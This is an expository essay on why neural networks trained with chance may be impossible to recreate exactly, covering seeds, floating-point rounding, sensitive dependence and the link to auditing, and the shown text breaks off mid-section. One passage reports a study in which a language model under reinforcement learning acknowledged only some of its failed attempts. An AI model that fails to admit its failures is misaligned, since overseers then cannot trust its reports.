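# Whether AI systems shaped by chance can be irreproducible

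## What it means for a learned system to be irreproducible

An AI system is irreproducible, as the term is used here, when nobody can rerun its learning process from the same starting point and get the same system. The question arises because most AI systems today learn their behaviour from data or trial and error, rather than following rules written by a programmer as older software did, and because that learning relies heavily on chance. This may make each system a one-off, which would deprive auditors, courts and regulators of something important. Whether it does depends on what counts as "the same system" and which of the chance events somebody recorded.

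### How a system learns, and where chance comes in

Most learned systems today are neural networks, which use long chains of simple arithmetic to turn an input (a photograph, say) into an output (the word "cat"). Adjustable numbers called weights determine which output each input produces, and a large network has billions of them. A training run is one complete execution of the learning process, from initial weights to final weights. Engineers usually save checkpoints during a run, which are copies of the weights and whatever else the run needs to continue from that point.

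In gradient training, the most common method, the program gives the network a small batch of examples and measures how far its outputs are from the target outputs. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and moves on to the next batch. A training run repeats this process many thousands of times.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from scores instead of a list of right answers. It acts, for instance by making a move in a game, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. An evolutionary algorithm randomly varies a population of candidates, keeps the better ones, and repeats the process. Engineers have used evolutionary algorithms to design robots and their controllers, mostly in simulation, because building and testing thousands of real robots costs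 too much.

Chance enters gradient training, reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms. Before gradient training begins, the program fills the network with random weights. The common software frameworks do this by default, as Raschka explains in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, a book on machine learning, so the final model differs each time someone starts the training. The error can be pictured as a landscape over all possible weights, with many separate valleys, and the starting point determines which valley the run descends into. The program also shuffles the training examples. In reinforcement learning, the learner also picks its actions partly at random so as to try new things, and each pick changes what it experiences next. In an evolutionary algorithm, the mutations are random.

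Designers introduce all that chance on purpose, but other variation is a by-product. In *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, an essay for the OECD, Gundersen classes random starting points and shuffled data as "algorithmic factors", and the choice of operating system and software libraries and whether the computer runs calculations in parallel as "implementation factors". He reports that implementation factors alone can change results enough to reverse a study's conclusion.

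### Why a computer's randomness normally repeats

The "random" numbers in a computer program normally come from a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a single number, the random seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a researcher who records that a run used seed 7 can give a second run the same initial weights, shuffles and mutations. A replay is a second run that uses recorded inputs and random choices to retrace the first.

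*Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) describes these generators as a compromise. Engineers want software whose outputs nobody can predict in practice, but they also need its behaviour to be repeatable so that they can test it.

The Ferranti Mark I, which a Manchester team developed between 1949 and 1951, had an instruction that took a random number from a source of electrical noise. The University of Manchester's *Mark 1 Story* lists a random number generator among the machine's new "one-off" instructions. Alan Turing, whose 1936 paper had set out the theory of such machines, had asked for it. Petzold (2007), in *Computers, Randomness, and Alan Turing*, quotes the historian Martin Campbell-Kelly, according to whom the numbers were not especially random, programmers struggled to find their mistakes because a programme would not do the same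 thing twice, and the instruction fell into disuse. John von Neumann had joked in 1949 that anyone who made random digits by arithmetic was "in a state of sin", but programmers have mostly used arithmetic anyway.

The problem that troubled the Manchester programmers is called nondeterminism, which means that a process can give different outputs for the same recorded inputs. A seeded generator does not introduce nondeterminism, but modern hardware can, because the parallel parts of a chip may finish their sums in a different order from run to run. A seed therefore helps a great deal in repeating a run but does not guarantee the same result.

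### Recreating, copying, repeating, predicting

"Reproducing" a learned system can mean several things, and a network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show the differences. The network multiplies its input *x* by *a* and then by *b*, and outputs the result. It is trained to output the same number it receives, so training has to bring the product *ab* to 1.

The program draws both starting weights at random between −1 and 1. It measures the error as (*ab* − 1)². At each step it adds 0.2(1 − *ab*)*b* to *a* and 0.2(1 − *ab*)*a* to *b*, which is the gradient rule with a step size of 0.1. If the starting weights are *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3, their product is 0.27. The first step moves the weights to about 0.944 and 0.431 and the product to 0.41. After a dozen steps the product is above 0.99, and the weights settle near 1.18 and 0.85.

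Recreating this network means running the learning process again from the same starting weights and arriving at the same final weights, 1.18 and 0.85. That requires the update rule and either the two starting weights or the seed that generated them. If someone chose the starting weights by rolling dice and then discarded the record, a new run will almost certainly start from different weights and end at different ones. For example, a run that starts from 0.3 and 0.9 ends near 0.85 and 1.18, and a run that starts from −0.9 and −0.3 ends near −1.18 and −0.85.

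Copying the finished network is much easier than repeating its training. Here it requires writing down two numbers, and the lost dice rolls do not matter. For a network with billions of weights, it requires copying a large file.

Repeating an output means getting the same answer from the same trained system and the same input. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, normally choose each next piece of text at random, with some pieces more likely to be chosen than others. A model can therefore answer the same question differently even when its weights have not changed, unless the operator also fixes the seed for this random choice or turns the randomness off.

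To predict a learned system is to say beforehand where a training run will end or what the finished system will do with a new input. A little algebra is enough for the two-weight network, but for a large network there is generally no known way to get the exact answer faster than running it.

Being able to predict a process and being able to run it again are separate abilities, and either can exist without the other. The clearest example of a process that nobody can predict but anybody can repeat is a program that Ladkin and colleagues describe. It starts with *x* = 0.534 and replaces *x* by λ(1 − *x*²) − 1 a very large number of times, then gives 1 if *x* is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For suitable values of λ the sequence is chaotic, which means that an arbitrarily small change in *x* eventually produces a completely different value, and nobody can practically say in advance whether the answer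 will be 1 or 0. But the program involves no chance, so a computer that rounds numbers the same way each time will give the same answer each time, though rounding may well make that answer mathematically wrong. Ladkin and colleagues add that processors have faults and heat up, and that programs that spread over several machines affect one another, so software that is deterministic on paper does not always repeat itself in practice.

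An older example involves no chaos. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) mentions a small programme that Turing had set up on the Manchester computer. Given one sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. The programme used only 1,000 units of storage, so anyone with access to it could have copied it and run it again.

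The dice-rolled network is the opposite case. Nobody can recreate it, but anybody can copy it exactly, because its weights are stored as digits in a file. People who download published weights without the training data or the logs are in the same position. Copying can also fail, for example on hardware whose behaviour depends on the physical quirks of a single chip. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) raises the possibility that human brains are neither copyable nor "reinitializable", because chaos in the neurons would make even a near-perfect copy diverge from the original within about a second.

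### What counts as the same system

So far, "the same" has meant the same numbers, which is the strictest of three standards in use. Two systems that meet it are bitwise identical, meaning they agree in every stored digit.

By a looser standard, two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs, within a stated tolerance, on a stated set of inputs, whatever their weights. The networks with weights of 1.18 and 0.85, 0.85 and 1.18, and −1.18 and −0.85 all return any number they are given. Their agreement is perfect only because the example is so small. Two large networks that agree on every photograph in a test set can still disagree on the next one, so a claim of behavioural equivalence means very little without stated inputs and a stated tolerance.

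The remaining standard applies to a training process, not to a single system. A process is statistically reproducible if individual runs differ but the distribution of results stays the same. In the two-weight example, the initial sign of *a* + *b* determines whether both weights end up positive or both negative, so about half the runs in any large batch will go each way. An engineer who has lost the record of the random draws can't recreate one particular network, but can still show that a second thousand runs have about the same distribution of results as the first thousand. AI Impacts makes a similar point about chaotic systems in general, noting that nobody can forecast the weather in detail much beyond ten days, but averages from past records remain useful.

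Gundersen also has a threefold scheme, which partly overlaps with this one. He grades experiments by how well a second experiment supports the conclusion of the first. If the experiment tests an algorithm that sorts pictures of cats and dogs, it is "outcome reproducible" if the second attempt gives every test picture the same label as before. It is "analysis reproducible" if the labels differ but the same statistical test leads to the same conclusion, for instance that the algorithm outperforms another. It is "inferentially reproducible" if even a different analysis leads to the same conclusion.

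He ranks an exact match last. Someone who runs the same code on the same data and gets an identical output has shown only that the result survives a change of computer. A researcher who writes new code, collects new data and reaches the same conclusion has shown much more. This ranking seems right for science, where the question is whether a method works in general. It is less obviously right for an investigator who wants to know about one particular system, such as the one that turned down a loan or steered a car, because a new batch of similar systems may not share its faults.

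### The argument in steps

With these terms the case for worry can be put as six numbered claims.

1. Chance shapes the final state of the learned system.
2. The dynamics of learning magnify small differences, so that a tiny change early on can lead to a different final state.
3. Some of the chance events leave no record, or nobody can make them happen again.
4. So nobody can recreate the system.
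5. Auditing a system, and holding people accountable for what it does, require that someone be able to recreate it.
6. So auditing and accountability are weaker for such systems.

Hardly anyone would dispute premise 1, but it does not establish irreproducibility on its own. The final weights of a run with a recorded seed depend on chance as much as those of a run with dice, yet anyone who has the seed can reproduce them. The case for irreproducibility therefore depends on premise 3, the claim about missing records.

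Premise 3 in turn needs help from premise 2, since a missing detail matters only if it makes a difference. The two-weight network shows how much depends on where one stands. Change the first starting weight from 0.9 to 0.9001, and the final weights shift by a comparably tiny amount. An engineer who had lost that fourth decimal place would have lost almost nothing. But start one run with both weights at 0.001 and another with both at −0.001, and the gap between them grows by about a fifth at each step. Within fifty steps one run has all but reached 1 and 1, and the other −1 and −1. This growth of tiny differences in a starting state into large differences later goes by the name of sensitive dependence. How far real training runs behave like the second pair, and for how much of their length, is a question for experiment. (The two final networks in the second pair also behave identically, which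 ought to give one pause before treating a large difference in weights as a large difference in anything else.)

The "nobody can" in step 4 is also ambiguous. A company may be unable to recreate its model because it chose not to keep logs, and it could keep them next time. If a system's history includes physical noise that no instrument captured, no change of policy will recover that noise. Premise 3 treats these cases as the same, but their remedies are quite different.

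A more serious difficulty is that "recreate" has to mean the same thing in steps 4 and 5, and its meaning can easily shift between them. Step 4 is easiest to defend if recreating a system means reproducing it bit for bit, because then a single different digit makes the attempt fail. But step 5 is hardest to believe on that reading, since someone who wants to know whether a bank's model treats its applicants alike has no evident reason to care about the sixteenth decimal place of a weight. If recreating a system only requires matching its behaviour, step 5 becomes more plausible, but step 4 becomes much harder to establish, because runs that end with different weights may well behave alike. The argument establishes nothing about auditing if the evidence supports step 4 under one standard and step 5 under the other.

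Premise 5 also needs an explanation of why a copy would not be enough. An auditor with an exact copy of the finished system can test it for as long as the budget lasts. But the auditor can't learn the system's history from the copy, such as whether the company trained it on the data it claims to have used, or whether different random choices in training would have produced the same fault. Premise 5 is most credible for such questions, but it looks too strong as a claim about auditing in general.

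### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of this idea comes from Turing. In a 1948 report, he described "unorganised machines", networks that were built largely at random and could then be trained for particular tasks. In his 1950 paper, he defined a "digital computer with a random element", whose instructions include throwing a die and storing the result. He added that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has such an element, because a machine that based its choices on the digits of π would look much the same. This is very close to the modern point about random seeds, that an observer can distinguish real chance from a fixed sequence only by trying to run the system again.

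Near the end of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing recommends including a random element in machines that learn, because it can help with search. Suppose one wants a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and work upwards, or pick numbers at random until reaching the answer, 81. The systematic method may begin in a long stretch with no solutions. The random method may try the same number twice, but it doesn't require keeping track of what has been tried. Turing regards learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and since very many behaviours would probably do, the random method seems better to him. He notes that evolution uses it too, and compares the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

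Premise 1 appears in Turing's work in 1950, as a recommendation. There is a hint of premise 3 too, since Turing liked chance partly because it removed the need for record-keeping, and he did not see this as a problem. He also expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent, and he presented this as a feature of such machines.

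His remarks on premise 2 point the other way. He wrote that in the universe at large, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. In his view, computers are free of this because they jump between clearly separate states, so reasonably accurate knowledge of the machine now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of it any number of steps later. This holds for physical disturbances, since a slightly low voltage still reads as a 1. It does not cover two stored numbers that differ in their last digit. Those are distinct states of the machine, and nothing in its construction keeps them from ending up far apart, as the runs from 0.001 and −0.001 did.

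The worry about accountability has a different source, though people easily mistake it for the same one. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, describes a hypothetical bank that uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm is not given applicants' race. But the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when the bank's system is tested on ten applicants whom human judges rate as equally qualified, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, or the product of directed evolution, it may be nearly impossible to find out why or even how this happens. If it is a decision tree, which is a readable chain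 of yes-or-no questions, an auditor might discover that it relies on addresses in poor districts.

The example is about opacity rather than irreproducibility, although it involves neural networks, evolution, auditing and blame. According to the surrounding discussion, algorithms should be predictable to the people they govern, as precedent makes courts predictable. They should also be open to audit, and someone should be answerable when they fail. Being able to recreate the system is not among these requirements, and it would not have helped. If the bank had repeated the training exactly, it would have had a second copy of the same unreadable network. A decision tree grown with unrecorded dice rolls, by contrast, would still be readable, including its use of applicants' addresses. The telling evidence in the example, the ten matched applicants, comes from testing the finished system.

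Courts deal with a malfunction by tracing its causes back to a negligent human. In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), Karnow, a practising lawyer and former prosecutor, expected this to fail once programs made decisions their programmers had not foreseen, in shifting ensembles spread over many computers and owners. He thought that making such programs predictable would make them useless. He proposed a "Turing Registry" that would compensate the injured without anyone having to prove which program or person was the proximate cause. The lack of foresight and the number of parties involved would both remain obstacles even if every program in the ensemble came with a complete record of its random seeds.

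Yampolskiy (2019) makes another related claim in *Unpredictability of AI*, that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its goals, even if they know those goals. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. One may doubt that predicting a decision requires the intelligence behind it, since someone could learn the decision by running an exact copy of the system on the same input. Yampolskiy might answer that running a program is not predicting it; he cites the view that one can't predict complex programs without running them.

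The outcome of that dispute doesn't affect whether a system can be recreated. A superintelligence could come from a training run that its makers can replay exactly, and the unpredictability proof would still apply. The two-weight network can't be recreated because its dice rolls were lost, but all its outputs are easy to predict. Yampolskiy's thesis also doesn't concern noise. His paper opens with Yudkowsky's remark that the unpredictability of intelligence is unlike that of a random number generator, which is the kind that premises 1 to 3 are about.

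Mind Matters' *Alpha Go as Alpha Maybe?* (2019), a piece of popular commentary, makes an argument close to this one, including premise 1, step 4 and a version of step 6. It says that deep learning has a "random core", from the order of the training data to chance elements in the algorithms, and that this "almost guarantees" that any attempt to reproduce results exactly will fail. It also cites the volume of data and tuning by hand as obstacles, and concludes that outsiders therefore can neither verify the systems nor improve them.

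The *Mind Matters* article states the case loosely. It ignores recorded seeds, so its claim that replication will almost certainly fail is unsupported where researchers kept and published theirs. It also treats reproducing a published result and verifying a system as one task. It says that without replication no one can tell how well a network that recognised a cat in a known set of pictures will handle the next picture, but anyone with a copy of the network and some new pictures can begin to find out. The article also has no counterpart to premise 2, and unless small differences grow during training, a gap in the record might make no noticeable difference. No other author discussed here puts forward all six steps either. The full argument combines an account of chance from Turing's line of thought with a concern for accountability from people who were worried about opacity and foresight.

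## How small differences grow during training

Premise 2 of the argument is that learning magnifies small differences. The classic example of such a process comes from meteorology. In 1961 Edward Lorenz wanted to re-examine part of a simulated weather record, so he restarted his computer model from the middle of an earlier run, using values from a printout. The computer stored six decimal places but the printout showed three, so he entered 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then drifted away until the two no longer resembled each other. Lorenz later illustrated the effect with a butterfly whose wingbeat alters the path of a tornado weeks afterwards, and "butterfly effect" became the popular name for sensitive dependence.

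### Doubling an error fifty-three times

Small differences grow even under a simple rule that repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225 and continues without settling. If a second sequence starts a tiny distance from the first, each step multiplies the gap between them by about |4 − 8*x*|. This factor is 1.6 at 0.3 and 2.72 at 0.84, but only 0.3 at 0.5376, so the gap shrinks at that step. Over many steps, the gap roughly doubles per step on average. A gap of 10⁻¹⁶, about the last digit an ordinary computer keeps, therefore grows to the size of the numbers themselves in about 53 steps, because 2⁵³ is close to 10¹⁶.

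*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the general rule that a gap of size δ reaches size one after about ln(1/δ)/Λ steps, where Λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average growth rate of the gap per step (here ln 2). Extra precision helps very little, because each further correct digit in the starting number delays this by only three or four steps.

But a difference of zero stays zero when doubled, so anyone who starts again from exactly the same stored number on the same machine gets the same sequence, digit for digit, however many steps they run. The chaotic program that Ladkin and colleagues describe repeats itself for the same reason, and Lorenz's model would have reproduced its earlier weather if he had typed in every stored digit. Chaos alone therefore doesn't make a digital process impossible to recreate, but it does make a nearly complete record almost as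 useless as a poor one. It took careful experiments to find out whether this also holds for the training of neural networks.

### One changed bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They switched off every source of variation, then trained the network again with only the last binary digit of one randomly chosen weight changed. Such a change can turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. After one pass through the training images, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. After three passes, one network classified 41% of the test images correctly and the other 31%, though both finished training at about 90% accuracy.

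One pair of runs could be a fluke, so they trained 100 networks with one-bit changes and compared them with 100 networks in which every source of chance varied, including all the initial weights. Two networks from the one-bit group gave different answers on 10.6% of test images on average, and two from the other group on 10.7%, so changing one bit had about as much effect as varying every source of chance. The results were similar for a small language model and for a larger network trained on ImageNet, a far bigger image collection.

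The exception was a linear model, which has no hidden layer between input and output. After a one-bit change, its weights stayed extremely close to those of the original for the whole run, and its test answers were identical. Adding a single hidden layer brought the divergence back. The two-weight network from earlier suggests why. If it had one weight *c* and an error of (*c* − 1)², the error would have a single valley, and every run would end at the bottom. Multiplying two weights together creates two valleys with a ridge between them, and near the ridge a tiny difference determines which valley a run ends in.

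### Loss barriers

Two runs can end in different valleys and be equally accurate, so comparing their final accuracy can't show whether they did. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested this by measuring the error at points along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error stays flat, both networks lie in one valley. If it rises, a ridge separates them, and the height of that ridge is called the barrier.

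Call the two lists of weights θ and θ′, write *L* for the loss (the error measure that training reduces), and let α run from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest value of

*L*(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − α*L*(θ) − (1 − α)*L*(θ′).

The first term is the loss of a blended network, and the other two subtract the loss expected from the losses at the ends. In the two-weight example, two of the networks ended with weights (1.18, 0.85) and (−1.18, −0.85). The loss is practically zero at both ends, but halfway between them both weights are zero, so their product is zero, the loss is 1 and the barrier is 1. Between (1.18, 0.85) and the swapped pair (0.85, 1.18), the midpoint has both weights at 1.015, and the barrier is about 0.001. The three endpoint networks behave identically, so a barrier is evidence of separate valleys and only indirect evidence of different behaviour.

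Frankle and colleagues trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different shuffles of the data and different random alterations of the images. When they split the copies at the very start, every network except the smallest had a large barrier, with error rising to the level of random guessing along the line between the two copies' weights. A 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 had no appreciable barrier when they split the copies after 3% of training, and a 50-layer network on ImageNet had none after 20%. Having less time left to drift apart doesn't seem to explain this, because on CIFAR-10 the result was the same when they gave each copy a full-length run after the split.

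Summers and Dinneen found a result that seems to conflict with this one. They kept their runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and introduced randomness only afterward, yet the final accuracies varied almost as much as when randomness was present from the start. Most of the conflict probably arises because the two groups measured different things. Networks in the same valley can still differ on individual images, so a run's valley may be determined long before its exact final weights are.

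### The Butterfly Effect experiments

In Frankle and colleagues' experiments, the copies receive new noise at every step after the split. A large barrier could therefore come from thousands of separate small changes, even if training amplifies none of them. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues removed the noise in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) and made a single small change.

They treat each training step as a function 𝒯, the training map, that computes the next weights from the current weights θ and that step's chance events ξ. Training repeats θₜ₊₁ = 𝒯(θₜ; ξₜ₊₁) until the run ends, much as the rule above kept replacing *x*. The symbol ξ covers the choice of examples, the random alterations of images and any irregularity in the hardware. If all of these are fixed, the final weights depend only on the starting weights. The experiment has five steps.

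1. Choose starting weights, either random or from a network that has already had some training.
2. Train for *t* steps.
3. Copy the network and change one copy slightly, from θ to θ + σε. Here ε gives the direction of the change and σ its size relative to the initial weights, so σ = 0.01 means about 1%.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same examples in the same order, the same image alterations and deterministic arithmetic.
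5. Measure how far apart they are.

The direction ε was either the gradient from a random batch, which imitates one extra training step, or purely random numbers. In a control run with no change, the two copies came out identical. This matters for recreation because it shows a full training run behaving like the sequence from 0.3.

Most of the detailed results come from a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. A change of 0.01% at the start led to a large barrier at the end. Kwok and colleagues then changed a smaller and smaller fraction of the weights, and changing one weight in about a million was still enough. They say this disturbance is well below the noise caused by hardware irregularities.

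The sensitivity faded quickly. The same small changes produced much lower barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training (about 125 steps). After the halfway point, only changes of around 10% produced any barrier. A wider, shallower network was less sensitive, and so was one whose learning rate (the size of the training steps) rose more gradually at the start. Combining these measures still did not remove the barrier for changes made at initialization. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether batch size and weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, make training more or less stable.

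A high barrier could merely reflect the order of the networks' internal units. Units can swap places, along with their connections, without affecting any output, yet two networks that differ only in this way can have a barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues searched for a reordering that would line up the two copies, but the best they found did not lower the barriers. They concede that a better search method might, but think this unlikely because the same method does lower barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights. They take the divergence to be a real difference in what the networks compute, though this doesn't establish how much the difference matters in use.

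### Starting from a trained network

Developers often train a network at length on a broad collection of data (pre-training), then more briefly on a particular task (fine-tuning). Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than ones that started from random weights. When they fine-tuned a fully pre-trained 50-layer image network, a 1% change to the weights at the start of fine-tuning left a barrier of 0.01 or less.

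Longer pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT from published checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pre-training. The last checkpoint gave the highest barriers on two of the five tasks. OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, also became less stable with longer pre-training when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They speculate that heavy pre-training may fit a model so tightly to its original data that it becomes brittle.

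Two runs can have a low barrier between them and still end with different weights. In one set of fine-tuning runs that all had a barrier of zero, the distance between the two copies' final weights (the square root of the summed squared differences) was 39.4 after a change of 0.001% and 40.4 after a change of 1%. The distance was almost the same even though the second change was a thousand times as large. In both cases the copies were in the same valley but at clearly different points, so all of these "stable" runs would fail a test of bitwise identity.

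### Growth without the textbook curve

In a textbook chaotic system, the gap grows as ‖ε‖e^(λ*t*), where ‖ε‖ is the size of the initial change. A change ten times as large should then give a gap ten times as large at every later moment, as long as the gap remains small. Kwok and colleagues tracked the distance between weights throughout training and found that it was almost the same for initial changes of different sizes. Neither this distance nor the barriers grew exponentially.

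Other work does find exponential growth. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports a clear phase of exponential growth in small networks, which lasts about 30 passes through the data in its example. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) finds that networks train fastest at the learning rates where nearly every run shows this exponential separation. Sensitivity to small differences would then be normal in efficient training, at least in small networks.

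The two sets of findings may be compatible. Exponential growth has to stop once the runs settle, as it did for the two-weight networks that started at 0.001 and −0.001. If the exponential phase in larger networks is short, changes of every size could pass through it early and produce similar curves afterward. This is a guess, and Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Because ln(1/δ)/Λ is not a reliable way to work out how many digits a training record needs, it is safest to keep all of them.

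### Language models and reinforcement learning

The image networks in these experiments are small by current standards, and recent work on language models suggests that later training steps can be sensitive too. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and applied a version of the copy-and-nudge procedure at ten checkpoints. Within 200 steps of a change of nominal size 10⁻⁵ at step 2,000, the two copies disagreed on the most likely next piece of text at 35.7% of positions, while their average loss stayed almost the same. When the change was made at step 4,000, they disagreed at only 1 to 1.5% of positions, even after 1,000 further steps. In two repetitions with other seeds, the sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500, the latter 70% of the way through the run.

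The exact timing should not be given too much weight. The learning rate at a checkpoint predicted the eventual separation of the copies' updates better than Liu and colleagues' sensitivity score did (a correlation of 0.98 against 0.64), so smaller steps may explain some of the lower sensitivity late in training. A run of 5,000 steps is also very short, and step 2,000 might count as early in a full-scale one. When they continued the training of an OLMo model with about 1.5 billion weights, similar nudges produced disagreement of only about 2%. That model had already had a long pre-training, so the smaller effect fits what Kwok and colleagues found, though this is only one continuation of one model.

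Liu and colleagues also made small changes to the running averages of past gradients that Adam, the usual training method for language models, uses to set each step. These changes made the copies diverge as effectively as changes to the weights did. A checkpoint that holds only the weights is therefore not enough to continue a run exactly, even with every later batch in the right order.

In reinforcement learning, small differences can also grow because a slightly different weight can lead to a different action, and so to different experience to train on. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. They kept the seed and data fixed and changed only how the program divided each batch, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but alters the rounding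 in practice. Across six divisions, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 33% to 46%. The share of failed attempts that the model acknowledged as failures, which did not affect its rewards, ranged from 19% to 85%.

Repeating a run with the same division gave a bit-for-bit identical result in all five attempts. The system was both extremely sensitive and perfectly repeatable, like the map 4*x*(1 − *x*).

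Feng and colleagues also restored a complete saved state from halfway through training and varied only the later random choices. In the most extreme of eight such tests, ten continuations ended with acknowledgement rates ranging from 11% to 88%. The typical spread was much smaller, and less extensive tests on the Gemma and Phi model families didn't show such large variation between runs. So the strength of the effect depends on the model, but in some cases the complete state halfway through training doesn't determine the outcome.

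Engineers also say that training "diverges" when the loss shoots up and stays there. This differs from two healthy runs drifting apart, but chance can decide it too. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four language-model runs that differed only in their seed diverged in this sense. With clean training text, none of 20 seeds did at any model size. The learning method also matters. According to *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026), one sudden jump in the learning rate permanently wrecked training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, but not with two rival algorithms. That jump is hardly a small difference, so this is weaker evidence for premise 2 than the one-bit experiments.

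### What a gap in the record costs

Premise 2 is well supported for networks with at least one hidden layer, most clearly near the start of training from random weights. Any unrecorded difference early in a run, however small, therefore matters when recreating the network. Losing the last digit of one initial weight makes recreation almost as hard as losing all the initial weights. Swapping two training batches in the first hundred steps has the same effect, as does using a chip that rounds one sum differently.

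Gaps in the training record matter less later in the run if the aim is a network in the same loss valley. An engineer who has a complete checkpoint from after the sensitive period, including the running averages, can often tolerate small discrepancies in the rest of the run. Judging by the experiments with language models, it is hard to predict when that period ends, and in reinforcement learning it may last for most of the run. If the aim is bitwise identity, the record must be exact throughout, because even the runs with no loss barrier between them finished with different weights.

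None of this shows that a record is missing, as premise 3 requires. Kwok et al. and Feng et al. recreated their networks exactly whenever they held everything fixed, even though a change in the last digits could alter the result.

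## Why a recorded random seed may not be enough

Premise 3 is that some of the chance events behind a learned system leave no record or cannot be repeated. The standard objection is that an ordinary digital computer has no such events. If an engineer keeps the random seed, the order of the training data and the code, a second run should produce the same system. Kwok and colleagues and Feng and colleagues got this result when they held everything fixed.

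Other careful researchers have not achieved exact repetition. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) describes small language-model experiments in which every run had a seed and the program drew its random numbers in a documented order. Reruns of one configuration still differed by up to about 0.02 nats (the usual unit for a language model's loss), and the difference could determine whether an unstable run stalled. For *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026), the researchers fixed the versions of all 129 software packages, took a digital fingerprint of the data and ran each training on a single chip. They still did not claim bit-for-bit repetition, so they trained with three seeds and looked for effects that appeared with all three.

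### The order of a sum

Rounding is the main reason that two runs with the same seed can give different results. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. Because the computer rounds after every addition, the result can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers.

In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The computer can't store 0.1 or 0.2 exactly in binary, and their sum comes out as 0.30000000000000004, while 0.2 + 0.3 comes out as 0.5. The two totals are adjacent numbers in this format, so they differ by about as little as two stored numbers can. Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiments showed how a difference of that size can affect a model early in training.

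The error can be much larger when the numbers differ greatly in size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The answer is 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In another example from the post, adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produces 102 different totals, although their true sum is zero.

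Running a neural network consists largely of computing long sums, and the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most networks divide each sum among many small processors called cores. Suppose 100 cores each hold one number and add it to a shared total as soon as they are ready. The order of addition then depends on which core finishes first, which the seed doesn't control. This is the usual explanation of why seeded programs vary, and it is correct for some operations. But engineers can make the cores add in a fixed order, or combine subtotals in a fixed pattern, and according to Thinking Machines Lab the loss of speed is negligible for the vast majority of operations. An important exception in training is calculating the gradients of attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. A widely used method lets the order of addition vary, and a common alternative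 that fixes the order does 40% more arithmetic.

The order can also change without any race. Software libraries contain several routines for the same multiplication and pick one at run time according to the size of the job. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, also choose between ways of doing a calculation. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *a* × *b* + *c*, which a chip can calculate as one instruction that rounds once or as two that round twice. Repeating a calculation therefore takes the same library versions, compiler and type of chip as well as the same source code, and sometimes the same job sizes.

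### Eighty answers to one question

Job size explains why a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently even when its temperature is set to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next token, which is usually a word or part of one. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so no deliberate chance remains and the same prompt should give the same answer.

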